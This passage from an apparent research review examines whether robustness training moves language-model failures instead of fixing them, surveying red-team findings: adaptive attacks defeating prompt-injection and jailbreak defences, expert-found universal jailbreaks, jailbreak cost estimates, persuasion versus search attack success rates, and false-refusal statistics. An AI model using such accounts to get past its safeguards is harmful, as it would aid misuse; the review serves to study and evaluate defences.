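| Markasserithodi and colleagues, CHASE | Yes | Higher than GPT-4's | Same five kinds of attack on both | Uncommon languages |
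| Pinneri and Louizos, guard models | Yes | Not matched | None | Paraphrases and unusual styles |
| Dubiński and colleagues, hidden misbehaviour | Yes | Not relevant to their questions | None, cues chosen by hand | Prompts with and without the cue |
| Anthropic's exchange classifier | No | Matched at 0.1% | Paid testers, unequal attempts | None |

The Qwen3 pair would be the easiest to test more fully. Running GCG for its default 500 steps instead of ten would take roughly 150 to 500 hours on one chip for each run of each model. If the ordinary model then failed as often as the safety-trained one, safety training would only have made the attack work faster. If a large gap remained when both models had the same rate of false refusals, that would be strong evidence that the training had moved the failure, although gradient attacks would still be a proxy for rare failures.

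## What red-teaming of current systems has found

Most published red-team results for commercial systems compare different models, so they can't show that robustness training caused a weakness. Some contain clues about whether a weakness is old or new, and they also show how much a safeguard's score depends on who attacks it.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test replays attacks prepared earlier, often against other models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked each of 12 published defences with the method they thought most likely to beat it. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

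Some of the defences aim to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user. The attacks came from search programs, a language model that learned from its failed attempts, and more than 500 people in an online competition. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that they had not just exploited flaws in the scoring.

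Two of the defences against prompt injection are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Competitors found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. A third defence adds a safety instruction that its developers tuned against known jailbreaks, and two adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time.

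For these three defences, the same types of attack worked with and without the defence, which suggests that the remaining failures were already there before the defence was added. If the defences had moved failures to new types of attack, those types should have worked only on the defended models. However, Nasr and colleagues compared which types of attack worked, not how often each one did, so they could have missed a defence that made one type more effective.

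They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much each attack needed. A defence that forced attackers to use a hundred times more computing power could therefore score as badly as one that did nothing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how quickly a fixed test can stop distinguishing between models. On known prompt injections in data from connected apps, scores rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models OpenAI released in July. On a set with stronger attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910.

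### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but they take longer to find in some newer ones.

In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, of AISI's red team, compares two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes and the second in just over seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

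That figure is partly a comparison of two different tasks. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes did not include time spent inventing one. If the second model's developer had only blocked that attack, the time would have risen sharply even if new attacks were no harder to find. But the team also had six more months of practice when it attacked the second model, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

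Davies attributes the gains to developers' investment in classifiers and robustness training rather than to models becoming more capable. In a public attack competition, scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models ($R^2 = 0.097$).

Safeguards have also been uneven across types of request. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The developer probably strengthened the safeguards on biology and left the rest much as they were, though the work on biology could instead have weakened the model's other refusals. Davies does not report how long the other requests took before that work, which would help show which explanation is right.

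AISI's 2026 results are mostly about cybersecurity. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI later changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the fix.

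Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's account, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and the jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as usual on public hacking benchmarks. By contrast, the disguises that got past Anthropic's older filters made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate.

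OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks that AISI reported. It had also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, so even a very large automated search can miss attacks that experts find. Automated search can also succeed, as in February, when AISI introduced a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

These findings do not show whether GPT-5.6's safeguards created any of the weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, which leave out the filters, so there is no sign of a large new weakness in its refusals. AISI had also already found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The weaknesses are therefore most likely older ones that were never fixed. Replaying the new attacks on GPT-5.5 would be an easy first check.

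Ordinary users would rarely see these failures. OpenAI replayed past conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the last reply, and forecast that it would break OpenAI's content rules about as often as GPT-5.5. For harassment, OpenAI expected about nine breaches in 100,000 replies. Even when a system's average failure rate is this low, an expert can still get past its safeguards within hours.

### OpenAI's biology refusals

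OpenAI's tests of biology refusals show more directly how failures can shift between versions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to severe requests and to dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes, and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused. The tests cover the models without their filters:

| Model | Unsafe, severe | Unsafe, dual-use | False refusals |
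|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7 | 8.9 | 1.1 |

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data on requests where earlier models had refused too little or too much. False refusals fell by almost nine-tenths from GPT-5.5, while unsafe answers to severe requests rose by about a third. OpenAI describes the change as a slight safety regression.

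The trade-off has improved over a longer period. GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer unsafe answers to severe requests than GPT-5.2 and refused far fewer harmless ones, although it did slightly worse on dual-use requests. None of these figures separates common wordings from rare ones, so they can't show whether failures moved towards unusual requests.

The filters around the model changed too. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they hinder some harmless users. Better detection, a stricter threshold or both could explain the increase.

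### FAR.AI's prices

FAR.AI's leaderboard puts a price on the search for a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results for four models, each of which faced 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones:

| Model | Estimated cost of finding one | Found by random attacks | Found by expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 | 63 | 385 |
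| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | over $14,000 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | over $14,000 | 0 | 0 |

Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok in cybersecurity cost $24. Some of the successful attacks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about 15 minutes.

Expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks far more often than random attacks were (77% versus about 6% for Grok, and about 46% versus 2% for Gemini). A price estimate based on unskilled search can therefore be far higher than what a skilled attacker would pay.

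FAR.AI calls its results a floor, meaning a lower bound on how vulnerable the models are. It held back some of its attacks and left out the more expensive ones that adapt to a model's replies. Its headline prices also assume an attacker who makes little effort, so some attackers may pay less than the $14,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difference. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before OpenAI released the model, while FAR.AI's search found none in the month of the release. OpenAI had mitigated the reported attacks by then, so the results do not conflict. But a few hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less than $14,000.

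The weaknesses in Grok and Gemini look like failures that robustness training left unfixed. According to FAR.AI, the attacks that exploit them all belong to known classes, and other developers already defend against each class. However, FAR.AI did not compare either model with a version that lacked robustness training. FAR.AI's ranking also does not account for false refusals.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

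A newer version of a model can be easier to jailbreak than the one before. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five language models from different companies classified the answer as harmful.

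All three models faced two kinds of attack: TAP, the branching search through rewrites, and PAP, a single persuasive rewrite with no feedback from the target. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Both together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
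| Branching search, replies only | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| Persuasion, replies only | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Fable 5.1, the newest, did worst overall. Part of the reason is that it replied more often than Fable 5, which gave no reply at all to 44% of attempts. The success rate is

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{reply}) \cdot P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{reply}).$$

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate under branching search rose by a factor of 1.74. The higher reply rate contributed a factor of about 1.41, and more harmful replies contributed 1.24. Under persuasion, the success rate rose eighteenfold, and the higher reply rate contributed a factor of only 1.3.

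Franco concludes that Fable 5.1 is less robust to persuasion than Fable 5, and that most of the change under branching search came from fewer refusals. This is plausible, but the rows that count only replies do not compare the two models on the same requests. If Fable 5 did not answer the requests where it was most likely to go wrong, its remaining replies would look safer than Fable 5.1's for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would use only requests that both models answered.

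Franco also changed the attacker between rounds, using one open language model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one against Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly across both kinds of attack. But a persuasion attack gets only one try, so its success may depend more on how well the attacker writes. Franco says that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle whether the change affected the results, and that nobody has done so.

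The child-safety results come closest to showing failures that moved from one kind of attack to another. Successful branching searches fell from 76 against Fable 5 to 41 against Fable 5.1, which Franco takes as evidence that targeted repairs work. But successful persuasion attacks on the same set of requests rose from 1 to 34, so the total fell only from 77 to 75.

Franco's study does not establish that training moved failures from one kind of attack to another. It does not show that Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 against search attacks on these requests, or that nothing else changed. The program that scored answers during the branching search also changed, and only answers that it flagged went to the five judges. The judges confirmed 94% of the flagged answers for Fable 5.1 and 60% for Fable 5, so the new scorer may have been stricter and passed on fewer borderline cases, which could account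 for some of the apparent improvement.

The new failures also do not fit well with the idea that failures are rare and severe. Persuasion takes the least effort of the attacks, and Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable to psychological manipulation, which succeeded in 46% of attempts. In cybersecurity, the success rate of attacks rose from 0.3% to 1.2%, compared with 9.2% for Opus 4.8.

Fixed disguises, such as encoded text, almost never worked. Franco tried six of them on every request, 46,956 attempts per model, and got 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. (He did not run this test on Fable 5.1.) The disguises therefore worked on at most 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5. A developer who tested only with these disguises would have judged both models almost perfectly safe.

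The study does not model the filters and monitoring that a deployed product may add, which Franco expects would lower the success rates.

### Newer models on unseen requests

Models could also improve on a public test because their developers trained on its requests. In Young's tests of guard models, some filters that did well on public prompts missed most of the new ones. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked chat models for the same problem in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments. They applied 13 attacks to requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and to a new set chosen to overlap with it as little as possible.

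They report that the attack success rate against newer models, from 2024 and 2025, was 40.2 percentage points lower than against older ones on HarmBench and 36.0 points lower on the new requests. They conclude that the gains mostly carry over to unseen requests. These newer models are still considerably older than those that AISI and FAR.AI tested in 2026.

The conclusion also depends on which models one compares. The 40.2 and 36.0 points come from comparing two small older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with the two most robust newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues tested nine models on both sets, and averaging all their results gives a much smaller gain:

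| Models | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Two most robust newer models | 19.8% | 22.8% |
| All four older models | 54.8% | 48.4% |
| All five newer models | 39.7% | 42.5% |

Across all nine models, the gain shrinks from 15 points on HarmBench to 6 on the new requests. Two of the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were about as vulnerable as the weakest older ones on both sets. The gains of o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet seem to carry over to the new requests, but that isn't true of newer models in general.

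These figures are also less exact than they look. The survey's results for Qwen2.5-7B on the new requests average 52% in one place and 62% in another.

Xu and colleagues also retrained the two small older models on HarmBench. Average attack success then fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 on the new requests, which suggests that the training helped almost as much with unseen requests.

However, all 13 results for the retrained Qwen model on the new requests are identical to those for the retrained Mistral model on HarmBench. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the 26.1-point figure is unreliable. For Mistral, attack success fell by 35 points on HarmBench and 18 on the new requests. About half of the improvement therefore carried over to the new requests, and the remaining gap could be a failure that retraining did not fix.

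Retraining may have moved some of Qwen's failures from other attacks to those in encoded text. Encoded-text attacks succeeded on 38% of HarmBench requests after retraining, up from 14%, even though the average success rate across all attacks fell from 56% to 36%. The retrained model appears to have been tested on only about 50 requests per attack, but an increase this large would be unlikely by chance, even among the 26 comparisons on HarmBench.

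In Mistral, by contrast, the success rate of the same attack fell from 47% to 2%, so the increase in Qwen, if it is real, may depend on the model as well as the training. Given the copying error, someone would need to repeat the experiment with more requests and several training runs before treating the increase as a drawback of robustness training.
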